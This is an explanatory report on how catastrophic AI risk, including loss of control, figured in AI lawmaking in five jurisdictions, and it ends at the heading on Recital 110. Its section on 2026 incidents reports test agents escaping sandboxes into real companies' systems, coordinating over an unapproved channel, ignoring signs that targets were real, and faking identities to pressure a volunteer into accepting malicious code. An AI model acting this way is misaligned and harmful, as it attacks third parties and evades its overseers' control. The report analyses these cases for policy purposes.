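# How catastrophic AI risk entered or stayed out of lawmaking in South Korea, the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom

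## Terms, lawmaking systems and records

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) contributes to mass death or very large-scale damage through deliberate misuse, accident or loss of human control over a system. Researchers and a few philosophers discussed it for years before it reached many legislators. Lawmakers first took up AI in about 2016, and until 2023 they dealt mostly with discrimination, personal data and the fear that their country's industry would fall behind. Since then, South Korea, the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom have all had to decide how far their AI rules should address catastrophic risk, and they have reached different answers.

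### Catastrophe, loss of control and extinction

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists four sources of danger: misuse, usually illustrated by a terrorist group that creates a deadly pathogen with the help of AI; a military or commercial race that pushes decisions onto AI systems too early; careless organisations; and "rogue" AIs that their developers cannot control. Other writers divide the field differently, and judging by the survey in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), the divisions are fairly subjective. The choice matters to legislators because fear of misuse leads to limits on who may use the most dangerous models, while fear of an uncontrollable system leads to duties on the developer before any customer uses it. Some American states have also set a numerical threshold for catastrophe, in deaths or dollars.

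Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) might copy itself onto outside computers and keep running after its developer has tried to switch it off. Experts disagree about how lasting the situation must be to count as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the same condition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, mainly distinguishes control that people could regain at extreme cost from control that they could never regain.

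Legal texts define loss of control more loosely. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found no agreed one. On their reading, the EU's code of practice for the most capable models leaves open the possibility that people regain control. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader, listing systems that deviate from their operators' rules or work beyond the scope their operators intended. The list ends with words about harm to humanity, but the grammar leaves it unclear whether they limit everything before them. If they do not, a customer-service chatbot that ignores a company rule would count. Stix and colleagues suggest three degrees instead: "deviation" for harmful but easily contained failures, "bounded" loss of control where the damage is great and containment is hard but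 possible, and "strict" loss of control for permanent and maximally severe outcomes such as human extinction. They warn that without a scale like this, officials may raise false alarms over minor cases and so feed the suspicion that the whole subject is speculative.

Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or permanent ruin. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) separates a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at virtually all intellectual tasks), from an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken societies until they cannot recover. Catastrophic and existential risks overlap with loss of control over AI but are distinct from it. A pathogen could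 kill millions while every AI system stayed under human control, and people could lose control of AI and survive in a diminished position. A lawmaker can therefore vote for legal duties to guard against AI-assisted pathogens while considering human extinction from AI implausible.

### Bias, privacy and competitiveness

Bias means that an AI system treats some groups systematically worse than others. In the mid-2010s Amazon built a tool to rank job applicants and abandoned it after staff found that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Privacy is about how personal data is collected and used. The South Korean company Scatter Lab trained a chatbot, Lee Luda, on private messages that people had shared with another of its apps, and the country's data protection regulator fined it in 2021. Both harms have victims who can complain, and usually an agency or body of law that already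 deals with such complaints, but catastrophic risk had neither when it came before legislatures.

The competitiveness argument is that rules must not make a country lose investment, industry or its lead over rivals. In June 2023, more than 150 executives of European companies, including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, signed an open letter against the European Parliament's version of the EU's AI Act because they thought it would damage Europe's competitiveness. The argument can be used equally against a privacy clause or a duty to test for catastrophic risks. It also persuades governments with no leading AI developer to protect. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied places outside the United States and China and observed that much policy there aims to secure a fair share of AI's benefits, such as computing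 power, skills and systems that work in the local language. They add that many of these governments find this the more pressing concern.

### How a problem reaches a legal text

Many serious problems never reach a bill. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a problem gets onto the agenda when people think government should solve it, somebody has a proposal ready, and the political moment is favourable. Persistent advocates, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, wait for that moment, and a disaster can bring it on. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), put more weight on the venue, meaning the committee, agency or court that hears an issue. One committee may treat a chemical as a farming matter and another as a health matter, so advocates look for the body that will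 share their view. Together, the books suggest that somebody must define a problem, press for action on it and find it a venue before it can lead to a law. Both books are about the United States, and their theories apply less easily to a one-party state.

### Who controls the agenda, and what the records leave out

In the United States any member of Congress can introduce a bill, but most bills go no further. The chair of the committee that receives a bill decides whether it gets a hearing or a vote. The Speaker then decides what reaches the floor of the House of Representatives, and the majority leader decides in the Senate, where most bills also need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. The minority party can do little more than ask the majority to act. In August 2026,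 for example, nineteen House members, led by Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), urged the Speaker to have the heads of the largest AI companies testify under oath. House Democrats also began to plan a select committee on AI in case they won the chamber, though Democrats on committees with a stake in AI might not support it, according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The fifty states also pass their own AI laws, which Congress can override through pre-emption.

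Of the five systems, the US Congress leaves the fullest public record, with transcripts, witness lists, successive drafts, recorded votes and written statements. These show which dangers a witness chose to discuss. In December 2025, for example, Hansen (2025), of Google, explained to a House panel in writing how a team inside the company constantly attacks its Gemini model to find weaknesses. The record does not show why the committee invited a witness or whom it passed over, and it leaves out much of the bargaining. When Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune negotiated over an AI safety bill in September 2026, the public learned of it from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

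In the European Union, the Commission, the EU's executive, has a near-monopoly on proposing laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, each prepare an amended version. The three institutions then negotiate the final text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and Council must both approve the result. The Commission can afterwards hand technical detail to European standards bodies or to the drafters of a code of practice. The proposal, the impact assessment and the two opening positions are all public. Historians of the trilogues depend on leaked mandates and on working tables that set out the rival texts in columns. The EU's General Court ruled in 2018 that Parliament could not, as a general rule, refuse access to these tables, but they seldom show who gave way or in return for what.

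The British government controls most of the House of Commons timetable, so bills that ministers introduce normally pass and bills they oppose normally fail. Backbench MPs and members of the House of Lords can introduce private members' bills, but these more often put pressure on ministers than change the law. Select committees, which are cross-party groups that scrutinise a department or subject, call witnesses and publish reports. The government is expected to reply, but the committees cannot legislate. Hansard, the near-verbatim record of debates, and the committees' published evidence make it easy to follow what Parliament heard. They contain much less about government bills that were never introduced, because ministers and officials argue over those in private.

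South Korea's National Assembly has a single chamber, and either the government or any ten members can propose a bill. Standing committees do most of the work on bills. When several bills cover the same ground, a committee can replace them with a single text of its own, called the committee alternative, which then goes through the Legislation and Judiciary Committee to a vote of the full Assembly. The parties' floor leaders negotiate over which bills move forward. The Assembly publishes each original bill, the committee staff's review and the minutes, so readers can trace a clause from one draft to the next. It is harder to find out why a clause was dropped, because party negotiators often agree on such changes before the minuted meeting starts.

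The Communist Party's Central Committee sets China's priorities in published decisions, and the State Council, the government's cabinet, turns them into plans and regulations. The National People's Congress, the legislature, meets in full once a year, and its Standing Committee passes most laws in between, usually after three readings. Ministries and regulators can issue binding measures much faster, and standards committees fill in the technical requirements. The public can see the plans, the drafts released for comment, the final texts and the standards, but not verbatim debates or a full account of who objected to what. If a Chinese law doesn't mention loss of control, the public record doesn't show whether the issue was never raised or was raised and rejected. Researchers can count words in American and British transcripts, but State Council drafting meetings and EU trilogues have no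 public transcripts to search, so low counts for them would be weak evidence that a subject wasn't discussed.

### From ChatGPT to the Bletchley summit

The same events formed the background to all five debates. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months legislators everywhere had constituents who used general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but none did. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind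 and Anthropic signed it, so the warning now also came from people building the technology. Critics answered that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms already under way, and that leading companies might welcome rules their smaller competitors could not afford.

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the EU all signed the resulting non-binding declaration. It focused on dangers from frontier AI, including misuse and problems of control, but also recognised human rights, fairness and privacy. The governments there commissioned the scientific assessment that became the *International AI Safety Report*. The 2025 edition covered bias and privacy, but the 2026 edition dropped both. Bengio and colleagues present this as a division of labour with other assessments,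 such as that of a United Nations scientific panel.

### The incidents of 2026

Until 2026, the case for worrying about loss of control rested on theory and laboratory tests. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk but were improving in relevant areas. Between July and September, four companies and a government institute disclosed that AI agents under test had entered real outside systems or acted against real people. All the tests measured hacking skill, and the testers had generally turned off some of the usual safeguards to find out the most a model could do.

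On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while looking for answers to their test. In its full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI added that agents meant to work separately had exchanged messages and pooled their efforts through an unapproved channel. One team had seen signs of this in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not understand what it meant. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had only six days in total on OpenAI's premises for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) put the number of agents on the message channel at about 1,200.

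Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and reported three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its models had broken into three organisations, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. At first Anthropic judged this closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, after finding a fourth case, it had changed its mind and concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and pressed on recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The difference matters to anyone drafting a law, because an operational failure calls for better test sites, while a fault in the model calls for limits on the model.

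Meta confirmed one break-in on 5 August and told Fortune (2026) that its model had behaved much as other companies' models had. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traced the break-in to a configuration error. On 18 September Google confirmed three incidents from May. According to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), Google's model attacked real companies, one of which shared a name with the fictional target, and stopped when the evidence showed that they were real. The contractor Irregular had run the tests for both Google and Anthropic, and it acknowledged that the same security issues were behind incidents at other laboratories. There were therefore fewer independent failures than companies involved.

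In the British case, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by one Anthropic model, in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and cautioned that its test design had helped cause the behaviour.

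None of this was loss of control under the strict definition, since people could still switch the agents off, but much of it probably was under Hawley and Blumenthal's wording. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 earlier studies and rated the evidence "weakly plausible", a grade for its quality and direction rather than an estimate of probability. Its main criticism was that results from artificial experiments may not carry over to real use. The review covered systems only up to mid-2025. The agents of 2026 acted on the real internet, which partly answers that criticism, but they did so under unusual test conditions, so some of it still applies.

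Members of Congress responded within weeks. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter on the Meta case that asked for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. Casar and colleagues, in their letter to the Speaker, called the incidents a possible early warning, then immediately turned to the millions of American workers who might lose their jobs to AI.

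## How often lawmakers raise catastrophic risk

The members of Congress who wrote letters about the hacking incidents in the summer of 2026 were responding to the news. It is harder to tell how much attention lawmakers had paid to catastrophic risk before then, because no published study measures it directly across the five systems. Researchers have counted speeches about AI, politicians' public statements, committee reports, bills and clauses already in force. Most were studying something else, such as how parties talk about jobs, so their figures are only indirect evidence of how often lawmakers raise catastrophic risk.

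### Speeches in parliament

Mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose by 21.3% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2025*. The count includes mentions of AI on any subject, so it doesn't show whether legislators raised catastrophic risk more often.

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, looked more closely at what speakers meant. They collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and searched them using word lists in many languages. They found 19,411 speeches that seemed to mention AI or automation. The share of such speeches rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. The true share is probably a little lower, because they deliberately made the search broad and expected to discard false matches later.

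A language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then picked out the 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work. It recorded whether each speaker saw a threat or an opportunity for workers and what the speaker wanted the government to do, with up to two labels of each kind per speech. Enablement and investment, which covers infrastructure, national capacity and help for firms adopting AI, made up 55.2% of the responses speakers wanted. Regulation or restriction made up 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation for workers who lose out 2.3%. The model and the main human coder agreed on whether a speech concerned AI and work in 97.8% of 538 test cases. A second coder agreed with the model in 85.8% of 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty. This agreement is high enough to trust the broad order of the four responses.

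In a looser, exploratory classification, national competitiveness and innovation made up 37.8% of the opportunities speakers described, and the fear of falling behind made up 14.8% of the threats. Parties in government favoured enablement somewhat more than opposition parties did, which matters most where ministers control the legislative timetable, as in Britain. The calls for regulation had little to do with dangerous capabilities. The largest group, 36.1%, concerned copyright and the protection of the creative industries and the media.

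These findings don't measure how often lawmakers mentioned catastrophe, because Chueri and Törnberg had no category for it and excluded every AI speech that did not touch on work. Even in early 2026, when AI speeches were most often linked to work, about two thirds of them fell outside the analysis. A speech about engineered pathogens or uncontrollable systems would normally be among those excluded. The 55 to 22 split is evidence only that lawmakers debating jobs generally preferred promoting AI to restricting it.

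The collection also covers only two of the five systems, the United States and the United Kingdom. It includes the national parliaments of some EU members, such as France and Germany, but not the European Parliament. It consists mostly of floor debates in lower houses, so it largely misses US Senate committee hearings, where lawmakers heard much of their expert testimony on AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) closely examines the themes of six of those hearings but does not count how often they came up.

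Kubli (2025), in *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing*, gathered 133 European Parliament debates from 2000 to 2023 that mentioned AI, with 5,019 speeches and 19,538 sentences. A language model proposed 83 ways speakers might frame AI, and Kubli cut them to ten, among them benefits, risks, ethics, regulation and innovation, plus a label for sentences with no frame. Sentences about biased recruitment software and about extinction could both fall under "AI Risks" or "AI Concerns". Kubli was testing a method and published figures for its accuracy, but not for how often each frame occurred. Researchers could recode the same sentences with a category for catastrophe.

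### Members of Congress, one by one

An informal count of the US Congress from January 2026 goes by member instead of by speech. Its compiler had one language model search the web for each member's public statements on AI. A second model scored how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and how much they worried about existential risk and about competition with China.

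Roughly 20 members of Congress, under 4% of the 535, took AGI seriously. The search found no substantial quotes about AI for 151 members.

About a third of the 20 members who took AGI seriously seemed to care mainly about losing a race to China. Others had raised dangers that fit the definition of catastrophic risk. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, had warned that malicious people could use AI to create new pandemics. Representative Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, had asked whether a state's loss of control could create an independent AI that the whole world would need to contain. The scores showed no clear party divide over AGI itself, but most of the members who worried most about a threat to humanity were Democrats. The most conservative members were more likely to talk about China alone.

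These numbers are approximate. One language model found the quotes and another judged them. Spot checks turned up few errors, but the scores were noisy. The method also can't distinguish a member who dismisses the subject from one who has never spoken about it in public.

### Reports by state committees

American states pass far more AI laws than Congress. By Stanford HAI's count, they passed one AI-related law in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. According to its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), state legislatures have since set a new record, while federal policy has moved towards deregulation. Many states first ask a committee to study AI, and the committee's report shows what its members considered before anybody drafted a bill.

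Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found such committees in 31 states and analysed the reports from the 18 that had published one. They counted even a single brief mention of a risk, provided the report presented it as a risk, a challenge or a concern. For example, they counted a statement that personal data might leak, but not "Data privacy is important."

One researcher then matched each risk to the 24 categories of the AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 700 risks from 65 documents, mostly research on AI's dangers. This let the team compare the share of state reports that mentioned a risk with the share of research documents that did.

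| Risk | State committee reports | Research documents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 61% | 70% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% | 17% |
| Privacy and security | 44% | 68% |
| False or misleading information | 44% | 37% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 11% | 25% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 5% | 33% |
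| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

No committee mentioned the last of these risks, the one closest to loss of control. For cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, Migineishvili and colleagues give 13% in their text and 16% in their table. The 13% must be an error, because two reports out of 18 would be 11% and three would be 17%. The category probably covers three reports, but fewer may have discussed mass death, because it also includes ordinary hacking.

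The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The Repository's compilers chose documents that set out to list and classify the risks of AI, so these naturally cover many risks, whereas a state committee might only have been deciding how its agencies should use chatbots. Ten of the 18 gave better government services as a reason for their work, and eleven gave economic growth. The gap between 0% and 48% therefore exaggerates how far legislators' concerns differed from those of researchers in general.

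The imbalance should lower the committees' figures in every category, but they mentioned discrimination nearly as often as the research documents did, and unequal performance across groups about three times as often. Something more specific kept the catastrophic categories low. Part of the explanation may be that a state agency can encounter a biased hiring tool in its own work but has no obvious dealings with an AI system that resists its developer.

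The sample also has only 18 reports, so a single one moves a percentage by more than five points, and their length ranges from 5 to 100 pages. They date from 2020 to 2025, and the Californian one is a 2023 report on generative AI. The sample leaves out a later Californian report on the most capable models, which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from a group of academics. The count may therefore understate California's concern about catastrophic risk, though it went further on the issue than any other state.

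### Federal bills, orders and guidance

The comparable figure at the federal level is low but not zero. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, including bills, statutes, executive orders and agency guidance. It uses the same 24 categories of risk. For each risk, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each document as having no mention, a brief mention or good coverage. Good coverage normally meant at least a paragraph describing specific measures.

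AI that pursues its own goals against human ones appeared in 38 documents, or between 5% and 6%, and ten of those covered it well. Documents normally treated almost every risk briefly, and usually fewer than half of those that mentioned a given risk reached the higher score. They often failed to say what should be done about other risks too.

The leading subjects were system robustness, security, competition between developers or states, and the failure of governance to keep up. The third, which the Repository calls "competitive dynamics", is the danger that rivals in a race release unsafe systems. That is close to the opposite of the competitiveness argument that rules will make the country lose its lead. Unlike in the state reports, bias was not at the top of this list.

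That contrast may be misleading because the study's archive holds documents that deal directly with AI and typically leaves out general laws that also apply to it. The archive therefore lacks older discrimination laws, which cover many harms from biased software, but would include almost anything written about loss of control.

Hung and colleagues also gave a bill that died in committee the same weight as an executive order that agencies had to follow, so their figures measure what officials and legislators wrote. The language model was checked fairly lightly, since the project behind the data compared several models with human experts on only six documents before the full run.

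### Clauses in rules and guidance

Schwab and colleagues counted what governments have put into rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions, including three of the five systems covered here, the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. They extracted 382 clauses on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents from legal and policy texts as they stood on 30 July 2026.

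Among the clauses on risk assessment, 11 covered loss of control and 11 covered help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Fundamental rights were covered in 21 clauses, cyber risks in 21, and threats to democracy or manipulation of the public in 15. A clause could name several risks, so the figures overlap.

Schwab and colleagues' method favoured the catastrophic subjects. They normally included a text only if it defined some kind of general-purpose AI or dealt with a harm specific to it. But they included any clause on loss of control or weapons, even in a law about AI in general. They made no such exception for clauses on fundamental rights, so the real gap between rights and loss of control is probably wider than 21 to 11.

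Clauses on testing and bans also rarely address catastrophic risk. Of 136 clauses on testing, four called for checking whether people could stop or override a system. Three of these came from the Australian state of New South Wales and one from India. Only two clauses called for testing how much a model adds to what a malicious user could already do, one in the EU's code of practice and the other in the British AI Security Institute's account of its own methods. Only one of 127 prohibitions concerned weapons of mass destruction. Bans related to loss of control were more common, but nearly three quarters came from the United Arab Emirates, where almost all AI rules are non-binding.

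Only 85 of the 382 clauses (22%) are in binding law, and more than half of those come from the EU (26) and Brazil (18). Ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no binding clauses of their own. Binding clauses are scarcest on loss of control. All five clauses that require someone to assess that risk before a model's release are European, but only one European clause on risk assessment is in binding law. At least four of the five must therefore be in non-statutory texts, mainly the code of practice, which binds only the companies that sign it.

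The dataset excludes defence and national security, where governments may well have unpublished rules about dangerous AI. It counts each section of a text as one record, so a long guideline can produce more records than a short, strict statute. Its definitions draw partly on EU law, which makes the EU look more complete. The researchers relied on checked machine translations of Korean texts because nobody on the team read Korean well enough.

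### Attention and legal force

In the available counts, which use different units, lawmakers rarely raised catastrophic AI risk before 2026. AI that turns against human goals appeared in none of the 18 state reports and in about one in 18 federal documents, and perhaps one in 27 members of Congress publicly took even AGI seriously. Discrimination appeared in 11 of the 18 state reports, and competitiveness was a routine theme when legislators in 33 parliaments discussed AI and jobs. The evidence on catastrophic risk is mostly American. It is indirect for Britain and the EU, and these studies include no counts of debates in the South Korean or Chinese legislatures.

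These figures also don't cover lawmakers' reactions to the incidents. The state reports end in 2025, the federal documents in January 2026 and the speeches in April. Schwab and colleagues stopped on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, before most governments could have changed any text. None of these figures would show a rise in attention since then.

Britain would rank far ahead of South Korea in a search for terms such as "loss of control" and "weapons of mass destruction", but behind it in a search for enforceable duties on AI developers. British official documents name more kinds of risk than those of any other jurisdiction in the dataset except the EU, but only in texts that make recommendations. Britain's 12 binding clauses are all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none puts a duty on developers of general-purpose models. South Korea's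 AI Basic Act does bind such developers, and it bases some duties on the computing power used in training, as laws about catastrophic risk usually do. However, it mentions neither loss of control nor weapons of mass destruction.

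## Fitting AI into product-safety law: the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to assess "systemic risk", but its articles on those models do not mention loss of control. The EU's voluntary code of practice, finished a year later, makes loss of control one of four risks that participating companies must always examine. Loss of control appears in the code rather than in those articles because the Commission's 2021 proposal covered products and their uses, and negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models only at the end of 2023.

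### Robots and ethics guidelines

Members of the European Parliament discussed loss of control earlier than most legislators. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a social democrat from Luxembourg, drafted a report on legal rules for robots. In an opening clause she warned that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and that, if people did not prepare for this, they might lose control of their creation and with it their capacity "to ensure the survival of the species". Parliament adopted a resolution based on her draft by 396 votes to 123 on 16 February 2017. Members kept the idea that AI might surpass human intellect in the long term but dropped the reference to the survival of the species.

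Members of the European Parliament called it essential for people to keep control over intelligent machines at all times, but most of their requests concerned ordinary damage. They wanted rules on who pays when a robot injures somebody, a compulsory insurance scheme, a register of advanced robots and a European agency to advise on them. Press coverage focused mostly on their suggestion that the most sophisticated robots might one day have the legal status of "electronic persons". Their resolution could only ask the Commission to propose a law. The Commission instead began with a strategy in 2018 and voluntary ethics guidelines, which it asked 52 experts from universities, companies and campaign groups to write.

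In December 2018 the experts published a draft that ended its list of critical concerns with a passage on "potential longer-term concerns", such as artificial consciousness and a general AI that improves itself without supervision. A note said that the group had found the passage highly controversial and had not agreed on it. The final guidelines of April 2019 shortened the passage, recommended regular assessment of such concerns, moved the examples to a footnote, and added that many people thought them unrealistic. No rule on catastrophic risk followed. The experts focused on seven requirements for AI already in use, including human oversight, privacy and non-discrimination.

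### A law about uses

In 2018 the Commission had no plans for AI legislation. According to Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, it changed course because the experts pointed to gaps in existing law, campaign groups demanded binding rules and some companies wanted legal certainty. She gives two motives for the resulting proposal of April 2021. The Commission wanted to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, above all non-discrimination and privacy. It also feared that member states would pass 27 different sets of AI rules and break up the single market, so competitiveness was part of the case for a law.

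Smuha calls the AI Act product-safety legislation "at heart". The maker of a toy or a medical device states what the product is for, checks the dangers of that use against common European requirements, and can then sell it throughout the EU. The Commission applied the same method to AI systems. It proposed to ban a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and to put stricter duties on "high-risk" systems. These were either parts of products already covered by safety law, such as cars and medical devices, or systems with listed uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

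The method depends on the provider having an intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has none. If a company built a tool for ranking job applicants on top of somebody else's language model, the 2021 proposal would have required the company to test the tool for bias and document it, while the model's developer would only have had to cooperate "as appropriate". A terrorist's use of the same model to work on a pathogen would not have been on the list. The Commission could have added new uses later, but only within the eight areas, so updating the list couldn't have closed this gap.

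Loss of control similarly fell outside the proposal. The proposal required human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to interrupt a system with a stop button or something like it. That duty covers a supervisor watching one system at one task, but not a developer whose model escapes supervision during training or testing, before it has any use. The Commission could leave the subject out without rejecting it because, as Kutterer (2024) points out in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, it was mostly thinking of narrow models trained for specific tasks, such as sorting images.

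### General-purpose AI in the Council and the Parliament

The Council noticed the gap first, but in November 2021, under the Slovenian presidency, it explicitly excluded general-purpose AI from the Act. The French presidency reversed this in 2022 and proposed applying some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes. The negotiating position that the Council adopted on 6 December 2022, under the Czech presidency, kept that principle and left the details for the Commission to decide later. Kutterer explains that this avoided a clash between governments with diverging views. The position also let providers escape the duties altogether by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms of use.

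All three versions followed the reasoning of the 2021 proposal. They treated general-purpose systems as a concern because such systems might be used in hiring tools or hospitals, and they still did not address AI-assisted weapons or uncontrollable models. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the Council settled its position.

The Parliament was slower and so had time to react. On 14 June 2023 it adopted amendments with a new Article 28b on "foundation models", its name for models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, involve independent experts, and document any risks they could not remove. These duties applied to the model itself, whatever its later use. Developers also had to maintain appropriate levels of "corrigibility"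 throughout a model's life, a term from AI safety research for how readily people can correct a system. Apart from that word, the article had little to do with catastrophe. Its list of protected interests extended the rights agenda of 2021, and its most concrete clauses dealt with illegal content and copyright.

Article 28b did not distinguish between models by capability, so a small European company with a modest model would have had much the same duties as OpenAI, although smaller firms got some help with them. The executives of Siemens, Renault, Airbus and other companies attacked this, among other things, in their open letter later that month. In October 2023 negotiators moved towards a compromise with stricter rules for only the most powerful models.

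### The three-country paper

France, Germany and Italy then objected to any binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper that leaked in November 2023, they argued that the dangers of AI lie in its applications, not in the technology, and that the Act should keep its risk-based approach of 2021. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do, how it works and where its limits are. The three governments wanted no sanctions at first but left room for them if companies broke the codes. Mistral, a French developer, and Aleph Alpha, a German one, had pressed for a similar outcome.

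The argument is strong for most of the harms in the 2021 proposal. A biased model harms job applicants only when an employer uses it to select them, and the employer knows the circumstances better than the model's developer. But the argument fails for a model that gives dangerous help to any user who asks, because there may be no company between the developer and the user on which to place a duty. It also fails for a model that acts against its developer's instructions before release. The reported text of the paper addressed neither case.

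The three countries together represent well over a third of the EU's population, so they could block a text in the Council with the support of one more government. Spain held the presidency and had to find wording they would accept. On 28 November it sent the other governments a compromise, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The presidency acknowledged that the Council and the Parliament were dealing with different parts of the chain of companies between a model and its users, but thought both positions arose from the same concerns. It promised "only very limited obligations", with codes of practice as the main way to comply. The codes look like a concession to the three governments, but the presidency had changed their function so that companies could use them to show they were meeting duties in the law. A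 company that declined to join a code would have to prove compliance another way.

### The last ten days of bargaining

The Spanish text already had the structure of the final Act. All providers of general-purpose models would have to document their models and respect copyright, and providers of models "with systemic risk" would also have to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The final trilogue opened on 6 December and ended late on 8 December. Comparing the November draft with the adopted law gives the best public evidence of what changed.

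| | Spanish draft, 28 November 2023 | AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute at which the law presumes the highest capabilities | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| At least 10,000 business users in the EU | Enough by itself for the stricter tier | One factor the Commission may weigh |
| Harms in the definition of systemic risk | Serious damage to products, capital, services and society, including national security, public policy and public health | Harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
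| Where the risk may arise | Sale, putting into service or use | Development, sale or use |
| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |

The lower compute threshold matters a good deal for catastrophic risk. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, so at the Spanish threshold the compute test would have covered no model on the market, while at the final threshold it covered GPT-4, the best-known model. Kutterer reports that negotiators discussed values from 10^21 to 10^26. A paper on regulating frontier models had suggested 10^26 that July as a simple way to identify models that might have dangerous capabilities. A developer above the threshold can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the rules to a model below it. The word "development" was just as important, because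 a developer can lose control of a model, or have it stolen, before selling it.

The final definition of systemic risk also included fundamental rights, which the Spanish definition had left out. The Parliament's negotiators used this addition to argue against the drafters of the code in the spring of 2025.

Kutterer finds the result confusing. A systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the definitions are circular and never set a level of harm. She adds that developers had already found most known risks in smaller models, and that a compute threshold loses its meaning as smaller models trained on better data overtake larger ones. She attributes the confusion to a shortage of time, a loud public debate about existential risk, and the convenient model of the Digital Services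 Act, which already required the largest online platforms to assess "systemic risks" such as disinformation. That law gave lawmakers a phrase broad enough for governments with different worries to accept.

### Recital 110

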